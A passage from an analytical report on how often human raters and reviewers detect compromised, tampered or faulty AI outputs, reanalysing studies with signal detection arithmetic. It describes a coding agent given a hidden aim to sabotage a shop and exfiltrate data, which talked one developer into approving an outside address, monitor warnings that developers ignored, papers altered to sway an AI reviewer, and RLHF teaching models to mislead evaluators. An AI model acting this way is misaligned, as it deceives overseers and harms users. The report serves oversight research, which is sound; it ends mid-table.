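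The third weak point is the assumption that suspicion follows two bell curves of the same shape. A simple alternative is that some compromised outputs contain a mark that raters always recognise, while the rest are indistinguishable from clean ones. To match the results for outputs judged singly, about 60% of the compromised outputs would need such a mark. In pairs, raters would then get all of the marked outputs right and guess half of the rest correctly, for a total of about 80%. They got 91%, which is hard to reconcile with this alternative. It seems that many compromised outputs that the panel cleared when it saw them alone would still have looked odder than a clean answer to the same prompt. However, a pair can reveal differences that a single output cannot, such as an unusually short answer, and those would raise the score for pairs whether or not the single outputs contained subtle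 clues.

Forcing readers to choose doesn't help if there is little evidence in the text of who is lying. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants earned money for picking the truthful one. They had all three contestants' answers and knew that two were lying, but overall they did only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

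### Why raters lean toward "clean"

Psychologists who study lie detection have long seen a similar pattern. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no training or special equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

Levine, a communication researcher, measures truth bias as the share of all messages that people judge honest. In Bond and DePaulo's averages that share is 57%, although half of the messages in most such experiments are lies. People who call most messages honest will judge truths correctly more often than lies, even if they can barely tell the two apart. Levine calls this the veracity effect. Levine also connects truth bias to a probability model developed with Park, in which overall accuracy rises or falls with the proportion of honest messages.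 The model uses the same arithmetic as the accuracy formula in the last section.

The lean toward believing statements can be much stronger. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans. They paid other people £0.50 for judging one statement correctly. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies, but the 510 who worked without an algorithm accused the writer of lying in only 19.2% of cases.

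According to counts reconstructed from the paper's percentages, the judges caught 40 of 255 lies (about 16%) and wrongly judged 58 of 255 true statements to be lies (23%). Their detection rate was thus lower than their false alarm rate. Overall accuracy was 46%, not significantly different from guessing.

These results can be compared with those of the panel that judged model outputs. The last column shows how far the flagging threshold lies above the midpoint between the two bell curves. A value of zero would mean that raters leaned neither toward flagging nor away from it.

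| | Lies or compromised outputs caught | Truths or clean outputs cleared | Share of all items passed | d′ | Threshold above midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo, averages | 47% | 61% | 57% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| von Schenk and colleagues, no algorithm | 16% | 77% | 81% | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Meier and colleagues, Llama 8B panel | 61% | 97% | 68% | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The panel could tell the two classes apart far better than the lie detectors could, but its lean was about as strong as that of von Schenk and colleagues' judges. (If the panel's raters made independent errors, the individual figure would be nearer 0.5, which is still well above Bond and DePaulo's average.)

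People in lie detection studies may be reluctant to call a statement a lie for social reasons. Bond and DePaulo point out that doing so implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious accusation. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) add that a mistaken accusation can damage the accuser's own reputation. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, an accusation could also cost the writer a £2 bonus.

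It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model, since flagging an answer in a research spreadsheet takes away nobody's bonus and accuses no one of lying. If social consequences fully explained the lean against flagging, it should mostly disappear when people judge model outputs, but it did not for Meier and colleagues' panel. Raters may still feel some social pressure where a flag reflects on a colleague or a supplier, or where they fear looking paranoid, but the raters in that study had little reason to worry about any of this.

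Another explanation is that deception is rare. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, summarise Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty because most communication is honest, and become suspicious only when they have a strong reason, such as an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. This explanation applies more easily to model outputs, because most people have read many clean answers and few, if any, that they knew to be compromised.

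If raters are more cautious when compromised outputs are rare, a detection rate measured on a half-compromised set will overstate how many they catch in ordinary use. Real raters may not become so cautious that they catch only 15%, the figure calculated in the last section for a base rate of 1%. People also don't always match their accusations to the base rate they are told. Von Schenk and colleagues' judges knew that lies made up half the set, yet they accused far fewer than half the writers. They may have held back out of lifelong habit or because an accusation would do harm, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Researchers could do so fairly easily for model outputs by varying both the true share of compromised outputs and what they tell raters about it, while keeping the outputs otherwise alike.

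The raters may also have cleared compromised outputs because they were told to look for signs of compromise and found none. Finding nothing may be only weak evidence that an output is clean, even though an odd phrase is some evidence of tampering. A rater who clears every output in which they notice no signs will clear nearly all clean outputs and miss every compromised one whose signs are too faint, even with no prior belief that models are honest. The good results in pairs suggest that faint signs were often there, so a lower threshold might have caught more compromised outputs, but they do not show why the raters set it where they did.

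Warnings probably increase raters' willingness to flag outputs more than their ability to tell which ones are compromised. In lie-detection experiments, making people suspicious tends to improve their accuracy on lies and reduce it on truths, with little overall change. If the same holds for model outputs, Meier and colleagues' raters caught more compromised outputs than they would have without a warning, and their 3% false alarm rate was also higher.

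People are sometimes reluctant to accept an accusation of lying, even when an AI makes it for them. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 participants ten written statements each, with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. Participants learned that the detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They followed the more accurate version more closely, but the more confident a verdict was, the further they moved away from it, especially when it was an accusation. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that participants with the better detector scored 76%, while the detector alone would have scored 90%.

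This is weaker evidence of reluctance to accuse than it first appears. Participants also moved away from confident verdicts of "truthful", which a reluctance to accuse cannot explain. They answered on the same sliding scale that displayed the AI's verdict, so when the verdict was near one end, they had room to disagree mostly in one direction. Participants also overestimated their own skill, which explained part of the effect, and they earned nothing for being right. The evidence for reluctance is that they resisted accusations more than acquittals.

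In an experiment by Von Schenk and colleagues, by contrast, judges could pay five pence for an algorithm's prediction. About a third did so, and most of those followed the prediction, including when it implied that the writer was lying. Judges who received predictions without asking were less willing to follow accusations. People who seek a second opinion may already be readier to act on it, or may feel less responsible for an accusation that an algorithm supports. In either case, an unrequested warning about a model's output might have little effect on the reader.

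### When raters may say that they cannot tell

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 31 master's and PhD students pairs of research papers. One paper in each pair had been manipulated, and the students were asked to identify it or say that they could not distinguish the two.

The alterations were meant to make an AI reviewer score the paper higher. The students were therefore looking for tampering in a model's input, so none of these results is a detection rate for compromised outputs. The comparison with Meier and colleagues is useful mainly for what it shows about the form of the question.

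Lin and colleagues report accuracies from 50% to 88%, depending on the kind of alteration, with between 24% and 72% of answers being "can't distinguish". For most kinds, the two percentages add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must leave out everyone who declined to choose. All the published percentages fit 29 answers for each of five kinds of alteration, which allows a reconstruction of the counts:

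| What the students could have noticed | Chose the altered paper | Chose the clean paper | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| Stray punctuation | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| Replaced words (two kinds, 58 answers) | 14 | 10 | 34 |
| Sentences recast in another style | 16 | 6 | 7 |

The highest accuracy, 88%, means that 15 of the 17 students who made a choice identified the altered paper, which is about half of all 29 students. The lowest, 50%, comes from four right answers out of eight. Of all 145 answers, 53 were right, 23 were wrong, and 69 were "can't distinguish".

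The 88% here is not comparable to the 91% in Meier and colleagues' study, because it excludes students who declined to choose. If those students had guessed and half had been right, overall accuracy would have been about 60%. Some might have done better than chance, since a person with a faint preference for one paper may still say "can't tell". Meier and colleagues' 91% is also the accuracy of a majority verdict, and a single rater might have scored closer to 82% if errors were independent. Even after these adjustments, the model outputs were considerably easier to judge. An obvious reason is that the students had to compare two whole papers in which most of the text could be identical, while Meier and colleagues' raters compared two short answers.

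Lin and colleagues then gave the students an altered paper on its own, told them what kind of change to look for, and asked them to mark the affected paragraph. With misspellings, 24 of 29 succeeded, though only 8 of 29 had picked out the misspelled paper from a pair. With stray punctuation, 18 of 29 succeeded. The other changes remained hard to find even with this help, with 9 of 58 answers correct for replaced words and 4 of 29 for the change of style. The students' confidence seemed to reflect how well they did, averaging above 4 on a five-point scale for misspellings and punctuation and around 3 for the rest.

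## Spelling errors and other visible cues

The students in that last experiment were good at finding misspellings once they knew to look for them. Meier and colleagues' raters noticed misspellings even though their guidelines did not mention spelling. In the revised paper, reprinted in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, the signs that raters commonly reported were odd spellings and unusual capital letters.

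Spelling errors are one kind of visible cue, a mark that a reader can notice without checking whether the content is true. If raters rely mostly on such cues, the detection rates in the last section are a poor guide to how well people would detect tampering that leaves no visible cues.

### How much the misspellings contributed

The evidence that raters relied on spelling is informal. Meier and colleagues cite their raters' feedback, but they don't report how many compromised outputs, or how many clean ones, contained a misspelling. They also didn't run a version of the experiment with the spelling corrected, so the size of the effect is unknown. Raters' own accounts may exaggerate it, since a misspelling is easier to remember and name than a vague sense that an answer reads stiffly.

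Length may have been another cue. The altered Llama 8B's answers averaged 147 tokens, against 235 for the ordinary version. For Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, the averages were 70 and 176. Readers can hardly tell that a single answer is shorter than it should be, but they can easily see the difference when comparing two answers to the same prompt. If length had been the main cue in pairs, raters should have done better with Ministral, where the gap was wider. They chose correctly in 86% of the Ministral pairs and 91% of the Llama pairs. With 100 pairs for each model, that difference could be chance, but the results don't suggest that raters mostly picked the shorter answer.

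How much spelling helped the panel can't be determined from the published figures, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes that some of the compromised Llama outputs contained a mark that the panel always recognised, and that the rest differed from clean outputs only in subtler ways, which follow the bell-curve model. It also assumes that the marked outputs would have been like the rest without their marks. If the flagging threshold stays at 1.88, the 61% detection rate and the score in pairs determine how many outputs had a mark and how many the panel would have caught without it. But the confidence interval for the score in pairs runs from about 84% to 95%, and the results change greatly within that range.

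| True score in pairs | Compromised outputs with an unmistakable mark | Detection rate if the marks were removed |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 58% | 7% |
| 91% (the observed score) | 42% | 33% |
| 94% | 0% | 61% |

The best single guess, in the middle row, is that misspellings and similar marks accounted for nearly half of what the panel caught. But given the experiment's results, the share could be anywhere from none to almost all. The calculation also has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones.

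### Why a reader would blame poor quality

Meier and colleagues predict that unwarned readers would blame a misspelling on the model's quality. They compare the misspelling to visual noise in a picture that carries hidden data, which a viewer would attribute to poor picture quality. A calculation suggests that such readers would usually be right.

The evidential value of a mark depends on how much more often it appears in compromised outputs than in clean ones:

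odds of compromise after seeing the mark = odds before × (share of compromised outputs with the mark / share of clean outputs with the mark)

In the middle row of the table, 42% of compromised outputs have an unmistakable mark. The panel wrongly flagged 3% of clean outputs, so at most about 3% of clean outputs can have contained a mark that it always acted on. Such a mark is therefore at least 14 times as common in compromised outputs as in clean ones. At a ratio of 14, a marked output is about 93% likely to be compromised if half of all outputs are. If only 1 output in 1,000 is compromised, the probability is about 1.4%, and a reader who attributes the mark to the model's quality would be correct about 99 times in 100.

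The ratio also requires comparing an altered model with its unaltered version, which few users can do. Someone new to a model doesn't know how often the unaltered version misspells words. If it does so often, even a long run of misspellings is weak evidence of tampering. A sudden change in a model that used to spell well would be more informative, although a legitimate update by the developer could also cause that.

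### The same mistake as a sign of a human author

In another experiment, spelling errors made readers think that a person had written the text. Heppell, Bakir and Bontcheva (2024), in *Lying Blindly*, collected short claims about the war in Ukraine, some made by people and reviewed by fact-checkers, others invented by ChatGPT. Twelve volunteers from the researchers' language-technology group judged 150 of the claims, 50 by people and 100 by ChatGPT. Three volunteers labelled each claim, and the majority label counted.

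The volunteers had some experience with AI-generated text, but afterwards they said that they had essentially been guessing. They also reported treating errors in grammar and spelling as a hint that the author was human. Heppell and colleagues note that raters in an earlier study by Clark and colleagues had done the same. The published scores are enough to reconstruct the counts:

| | Panel says ChatGPT | Panel says human |
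|---|---|---|
| 100 claims by ChatGPT | 42 | 58 |
| 50 claims by people | 19 | 31 |

The panel was right about 73 of the 150 claims (49%), and its d′ of about 0.1 means it could barely tell the two classes apart. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was very low or negative. The spelling rule evidently did not help much, though nobody measured how often raters applied it or how often it misled them. The claims averaged about 20 tokens, so most had little room for any mistake.

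The volunteers could have noticed other differences between the two sets. Heppell and colleagues used a program to count words and punctuation, and found that the human claims had much more punctuation (a correlation of 0.59 with human authorship) and more numbers (0.35). ChatGPT's claims more often included statements that one thing caused another (0.51). None of ChatGPT's claims referred to an individual, even by a title such as "president", whereas the human claims often mentioned politicians. A volunteer who knew this could have correctly labelled every claim about Trump or Putin as human. The texts were therefore distinguishable, but the panel relied on a familiar rule about errors and missed a better one that applied to this particular set.

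Readers who take a misspelling as a sign of a human author and readers who take it as a sign of tampering may both believe that language models normally spell correctly, so an error means the text is not ordinary model output. Their conclusion depends on which alternatives the experimenters have mentioned. Heppell and colleagues' volunteers were choosing between a model and a person, while Meier and colleagues' raters were choosing between a standard model and a compromised one. In everyday use, a reader may have both a human author and a compromised model in mind, or neither. Someone who receives a slightly misspelt message could conclude that a colleague typed it and be reassured, when the error should have made them look more closely.

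Programs that learn to detect misinformation have a similar weakness. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite true and false items in contrasting styles. They then trained detection programs on sets in which style correlated with truth, and tested them on sets in which the correlation was reversed. BERT, a widely used type of program, scored 78% on average under normal conditions but 7% when the misleading feature was simple or complex wording. That is far worse than guessing, because BERT had learned to associate each kind of wording with what was now the wrong answer. Large language models that had not been trained on these sets were hardly affected, but they scored only 54% to 59% to begin with.

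This evidence is about programs, but it illustrates a risk in training human raters with examples. If all the compromised outputs in a training set contain misspellings, raters can do very well by learning to spot misspellings, but they will then do badly on compromised outputs that are spelled correctly.

### Friendly and fluent answers

Tone, like spelling, can affect how readers judge an answer, even when the content is plainly wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received an answer containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The answers were written in a more or a less conversational style,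 and participants who got the more conversational version found it more credible.

The researchers link the effect to a common belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Participants seemed to hold this belief less strongly when the assistant was chatty. Sundar also suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person who asked.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants were warned about possible errors or could check for them. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before going on, some could click if they wished, and the rest had none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. Nearly half of those who had the chance did so. Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more doubtful already, so checking may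 not explain all of the fall in trust.

Because every participant in this experiment received false information, the results show that a conversational tone makes people trust false answers more, but not that it makes them worse at telling false answers from true ones. The same tone might raise the credibility of true answers just as much. In signal detection theory, that would be a higher flagging threshold with no change in d′.

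A study has to vary both the style and the truth of the answers to separate their effects. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises research in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. These users may still have taken correctness into account. If eloquence and correctness each add a certain amount to a rating, the two systems will get equal ratings whenever those amounts are equal, whatever their size.

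Invented numbers make the point. If eloquence and correctness each add one point on a seven-point scale, the ratings might be:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 4 | 5 |
| Eloquent | 5 | 6 |

Users in this example notice errors and rate the system lower for them, but an eloquent style makes up the loss, so the eloquent, wrong system gets the same rating as the curt, correct one. Those two ratings would also match if neither correctness nor style mattered, because all four ratings would be 4. Only the ratings of the eloquent, correct system and the curt, wrong one can distinguish these cases. The first case seems likelier, because it would be surprising if correctness had no effect on anyone. Even then, the result is a warning for anyone who relies on users' impressions, because people may rate an answer highly for its prose.

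Neither study asked people whether the system had been compromised. Rating credibility also differs from flagging an output as suspect, because someone may give a chatbot five out of seven and still look the claim up before acting on it.

### Faults that are harder to point to

Many faults are harder to spot than a misspelt word but, unlike a hidden slant, can be pointed to on the page with some effort. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on financial writing, looked for figures in its summaries that had no basis in the source text, and sorted these faults by how explicit they were. Nobody had tampered with the model to serve an outside party, so this report classes its outputs as clean despite their faults.

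The fine-tuned model wrote in a more professional style and produced tidier bullet points than the original, but a detection program found invented currency amounts in 82.5% of its 240 summaries, compared with about 5% for the original. The rate was 90.8% for a second version with extra training in arithmetic. Li and Liu attribute much of this to stock phrases that the models had memorised and inserted regardless of the source, such as a statement about operating cash flow with a number attached.

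To check the program, two annotators independently applied written definitions to a sample of the outputs, using the source texts. Their agreement fell as the faults became less explicit:

| Unsupported claim | Example | Kappa | Raw agreement | Faults both annotators found but the program missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency amount | "USD 1.3 billion" | 0.883 | 95% | 1 of 88 |
| Number without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 0.657 | 84% | 34 of 73 |
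| Implied quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 0.451 | 73% | 16 of 35 |

The kappas come from 200 outputs and the other figures from 150. Raw agreement fell along with kappa, and even the least common fault appeared in about a third of the outputs, according to the annotators' shared verdicts. Kappa therefore did not fall merely because one label became rare, an effect explained in an earlier section.

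The table measures agreement between annotators, whose shared verdict was the only standard of truth, so it doesn't show that people miss more as faults become subtler. Li and Liu report that, for numbers without a currency, the annotators mostly disagreed about whether "3.3 billion" should count as a separate fault when it appeared inside "USD 3.3 billion". The annotators were disputing the definition, and both had presumably seen the number.

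For implied quantities, most disagreements concerned outputs from the original model, which had often correctly repeated a phrase such as "remained stable" from the source. In these cases, one annotator may have flagged a faithful paraphrase, which would be a false alarm rather than a miss. The annotators also did well with less explicit faults, jointly identifying 34 unsupported numbers that the program had missed (last column of the table). But the falling kappas suggest that the less explicit a fault is, the more a rater's verdict depends on how the instructions define it.

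Wan and colleagues come closer to measuring detection, because they knew what the model had been asked to write. Three experts judged the rewritten items, and their answers matched the instructions with an average kappa of 0.902 for sentiment, tone and simple or complex wording. Kappa was 0.035, barely better than chance, for the supposed age or gender of the author.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the language model failed to imitate the authors, not that the experts failed to notice the evidence. The score alone is compatible with both explanations, as is a low detection rate. If a program could reliably sort the same items by intended age, that would prove the evidence was there and the experts missed it.

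### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

Training that makes a model's answers look good can sometimes make their faults harder to see. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training mentioned earlier, rewards answers that people prefer. If raters can't recognise some errors, RLHF also rewards answers containing those errors.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with a reading comprehension task and a programming task, in both of which a computer could determine the right answer. The researchers recruited evaluators through universities and the freelance marketplace Upwork to judge answers from the same model before and after the training. They compared how often the answers were correct with how often the evaluators thought so.

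A hypothetical example shows why both numbers are necessary. Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 75%, which on its own would look like an improvement even though the model is no more accurate.

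The paper's most relevant measure is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. The researchers call this the false positive rate, but in terms of catching errors it is a miss rate. They calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, if training had fixed the easy mistakes, evaluators would have seemed to get worse only because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. The researchers conclude that the training made the model better at misleading evaluators in both tasks.

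That finding was about 2024 models, but the 2026 results of *Justified or Just Convincing?*, described earlier, are consistent with it. Rewording the justifications in that study did not help expose more errors, which suggests that a confident tone is not all that hides them.

Compromised models are usually altered versions of ordinary models, many of which have had this kind of training. A planted falsehood may therefore appear in the same persuasive prose as any other answer, though no experiment described here has tested whether that makes the falsehood harder to catch.

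### What a clean surface tells a rater

The absence of odd spellings in a text is weak evidence against the particular alteration that Meier and colleagues studied. Suppose that 1 in 100 outputs has been altered in that way. On the middle estimate, where 42% of compromised outputs have an unmistakable mark, finding no mark lowers the chance of compromise to about 1 in 165. On the estimate most favourable to spelling as a cue, the chance falls to about 1 in 230, and on the least favourable it hardly changes.

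For other kinds of tampering, correct spelling may be no evidence that an output is clean. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction to recommend one accounting program, or to give a false departure time, should spell as well as usual. Spelling errors are then equally common in compromised and clean outputs, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and checking the spelling doesn't change the odds. The studies of tone suggest that good prose may still give raters unwarranted reassurance.

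An experiment to isolate the effect of spelling would need four versions of a set of answers:

| | Original spelling | Changed spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised outputs | Left as the altered model wrote them | An editor corrects spelling and capitals only |
| Clean outputs | Left as the ordinary model wrote them | An editor adds errors of the same kind and number |

The editor should not know the purpose of the study, and the compromised and clean answers should be of similar length so that raters cannot use length to tell them apart. Each rater would judge answers one at a time and see only one version of any answer. The drop in flags when misspellings are corrected in compromised answers would measure how much detection depends on them. The rise in flags when misspellings are added to clean answers would show how often raters flag an ordinary model because of spelling alone. If corrected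 compromised answers still drew more flags than unedited clean ones, raters would have to be noticing something other than spelling.

A large effect would be fairly easy to find. The experiment would need about 50 independent judgements of each compromised version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 61% to 33%, the middle estimate. Detecting a fall of only ten points would take nearly 400 per version, and more if the same few people judged many answers.

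In a spelling experiment, half of the raters should receive no warning about tampering. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) used a comparable design to study invented content, showing 419 participants genuine answers and answers with minor or major fabrications, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The unwarned raters in the spelling experiment could do an ordinary task with the answers, then say whether anything seemed unusual and what they thought caused it. Their explanations would directly test Meier and colleagues' prediction by showing how many people who notice a misspelling blame a careless model, how many think a person wrote the text, and how many suspect tampering.

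## Experiments with faults planted in reviewers' ordinary work

Meier and colleagues' raters knew they were looking for compromised outputs. In ordinary life, people usually come across such outputs while doing something else, such as building a website or choosing between job candidates, and have no particular reason to suspect them. Several experiments imitate this situation. Researchers give participants a task to do with help from an AI system, plant a fault in its output, and record what happens to the fault.

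The results vary widely. In one experiment, 6% of participants kept the fault out of the finished work. In another, people caught 82% of one kind of error. Much of the difference comes from how much of the work of catching a fault each experiment left to the participant.

### Looking, noticing and acting

To stop a planted fault, a person has to look at the part of the output that contains it, notice that something is wrong, and act on that by rejecting, correcting or reporting the output. The share of faults that people stop is therefore a product:

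share stopped = share looked at × share of those noticed × share of those acted on

In a hypothetical example, developers open the relevant file in 20% of sessions, spot the fault in half of those, and reject the code in 90% of the cases where they spot it. They stop 9% of the faults. Teaching them to spot every fault they look at would raise this only to 18%. Getting them to open the file in every session would raise it to 45%, if they spotted the fault as often in the added sessions. A low share of faults stopped is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also measured each step.

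Noticing a fault is not sharply separate from acting on it, because doubt comes in degrees. A developer may find a piece of code slightly odd and approve it anyway. In signal detection terms, their suspicion stayed below their threshold for flagging.

### Code that developers barely read

In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), over 100 developers each worked for about five hours with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. The agent had a hidden aim to sabotage the project. Further details come from a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* The researchers, from Northeastern University, had 107 developers build an online shop in five stages. Of these, 70% had more than three years' coding experience and 86% reported a security-related background. Each agent also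 tried to send personal data invented by the researchers to an outside address. Participants learned of this only at the end.

In 19 sessions, a second AI model monitored the agent and could display warnings. In the other 88 sessions, the malicious code ended up in the project 83 times (94%), and developers kept it out five times (6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 13%). Results were broadly similar for all four agents in the study.

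The paper's abstract describes the 94% as developers who failed to detect the sabotage, but the figure reflects the outcome of all three steps. A developer who felt uneasy and approved the code anyway would be among the 83. The newsletter's totals for detecting and stopping the sabotage also differ slightly. It reports that 11 developers caught the sabotage, with or without the monitor, while the session counts imply that 12 sessions ended without the malicious code.

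Many developers seem to have failed at the first step. The abstract attributes the result to minimal code review, plausible cover stories and too much trust in the agents. One participant said, "I'm always used to clicking approve directly." According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, developers judged the agent by whether the automated tests passed. Such tests can show that a shop's checkout works, but they provide little evidence about whether the program also does something nobody asked for.

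Inspecting the code did not always lead developers to reject it. One developer rightly questioned an outside address, but approved it after the compromised agent said it was necessary.

Developers' trust in coding agents rose slightly during the task, from 3.52 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, then fell to 2.98 when the researchers revealed the sabotage. Those who caught the sabotage started with lower trust than those who missed it (3.18 against 3.56). Only 11 developers caught it, so this difference is weak evidence about what makes a good reviewer.

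Every agent had the hidden aim, so the study had no clean sessions and cannot be used to calculate a false alarm rate. Without that rate, we cannot work out from the 6% how well developers could tell compromised projects from clean ones. If they would also have rejected 6% of clean projects, they could not tell the two apart at all (a d′ of 0). If they would have rejected only 1 clean project in 1,000, their d′ would be about 1.5, meaning they could tell the two apart fairly well but almost never became suspicious enough to act. The result for the project's owner is the same in both cases, but the remedy would differ.

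The experiment also covered just one application and one kind of sabotage, so other kinds may be easier or harder to catch.

Participants in the study by Li and colleagues described similar habits. One said they checked the first few items and trusted the rest once those matched. Only 24% of participants shown a one-time safety notice at the start confirmed that they had seen it. Yet 75.9% of all participants had said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output. Those who reported frequent checking noticed the planted faults at almost the same rate as those who reported checking less (8.26% against 8.22%). An organisation that asks its staff whether they review AI output carefully will therefore learn little about whether they do.

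### Noticing, with and without being asked to check

The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to isolating the second step, because the researchers asked participants directly what they had noticed. Each participant did three of nine tasks, which included writing cover letters, preparing a medical report and comparing transport prices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three safety notices.

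| Safety notice | Noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| Shown once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Shown beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

With the one-time notice, only 2.7% correctly described what had gone wrong. With the alert, the figure was apparently 17.2%. (The paper calls both numbers perception rates at one point, but elsewhere it gives 2.7% as the rate of correct identification.)

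These three rates are probably shares of tasks rather than of people. They average 14.1% in the paper's tables, which would mean about 43 of the 303 participants, but the paper elsewhere counts 85 participants who perceived an attack. Both figures fit if participants noticed something in about one task in seven, and 28% of them noticed something at least once in three tasks. The group sizes are also inconsistent. The text describes three groups of about 100, while the tables list 183, 60 and 60, and only the sizes in the tables produce the 14.1% average.

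The looser measure counts answers of "Unsure", so it also includes people who were puzzled by something harmless. Every task contained a planted fault, so it is unknown how many people would have given the same answer about a clean assistant. The gap between 8.6% and 2.7% suggests that many who noticed something had only a vague doubt or noticed the wrong thing.

In the cover-letter task, the planted fault was an odd spelling in the letter, a visible cue of the kind that Meier and colleagues' raters often reported. People writing a job application have good reason to care about spelling, but only 6.3% reported anything unusual with the one-time notice, compared with 40% with the interrupting alert. Detection rose similarly in a web search task, from 9.8% to 50%, but only from 7.9% to 15% when people compared transport prices and from 9.3% to 15% when they dealt with emails.

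Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, because people can check a letter by rereading it but have to look up a fare elsewhere. That is plausible, but the group with alerts had only about 20 people per task, so 40% is about 8 people and 15% about 3. Still, a visible cue seems to help little if nobody is looking for it.

People notice much more when their job is to check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and the workers accepted it or flagged it as incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, and they scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

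Workers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One of the correct values was hard to judge for a similar reason, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

These percentages and the overall accuracy of about 67% allow an estimate of the overall rates if each of the four wrong values contained a different kind of error, as the description of the experiment suggests.

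| | Wrong values flagged | Right values accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tables | 67% | 67% | 0.9 |
| The five easier tables | 79% | about 90% | 2.1 |
| The two that required the rules | 31% | 21% | −1.3 |

On the easier tables, a single worker did about as well as Meier and colleagues' panel of three. On the two hard tables, workers scored far below the roughly 50% expected from careless guessing, so most of them probably misunderstood the rules in the same way. The timing supports this, since workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. A majority vote would not help on the hard tables, because the majority was wrong on both.

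Beck and colleagues also required some workers to enter the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong. These workers flagged fewer values, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. The abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions only the extra misses. However, overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% against 66%), and there was no difference in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made workers more reluctant to flag values, but no better or worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

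Whether workers first saw three right or three wrong values made no meaningful difference to how they judged the rest. But workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms.

The gain in accuracy partly reflects how many of the values were wrong. Suppose sceptics' flagging rate is 10 percentage points higher for wrong values and also 10 points higher for right ones. With four wrong values out of seven, their accuracy rises by about 1.4 points. If only 1 value in 100 were wrong, their accuracy would fall by almost 10 points. The result is good evidence that sceptics miss fewer errors, but it doesn't show that they would review a system more accurately if it were usually right.

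### Seeing an error and leaving it in place

The monitor in *Coding With "Enemy"* spared developers much of the work of spotting sabotage themselves. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, it flagged the sabotage in 16 of 19 sessions, with a correct and clearly displayed warning. Developers still accepted the malicious code in 9 of those 16 sessions and stopped it in the other 7 (44%), up from 6% without a monitor. With so few sessions, the true share stopped after a warning could be anywhere from 23% to 67%. In all three sessions where the monitor missed the sabotage, the developer missed it too.

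Minimal code review was the main cause of six of the nine acceptances, so those developers may never have examined the code that the warning concerned. It may therefore be wrong to call all nine a failure to act. A person who sees a warning still has to look at the code to decide whether to believe it, and may have learned from other software that most warnings are harmless.

According to the newsletter, experience offered no protection, since 67% of the nine had more than three years of it. The share among all participants was similar, at 70%. But only 44% of the nine had a security background, compared with 86% of all participants. If both figures use the same definition, a security background may well have helped people take the warning seriously.

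A better test of the third step would make the error easy to see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came close to this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. A label attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI system. Teachers then gave their own grade.

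A teacher who left the grade at 5 would be three points from the fair one. The average distances were:

| | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
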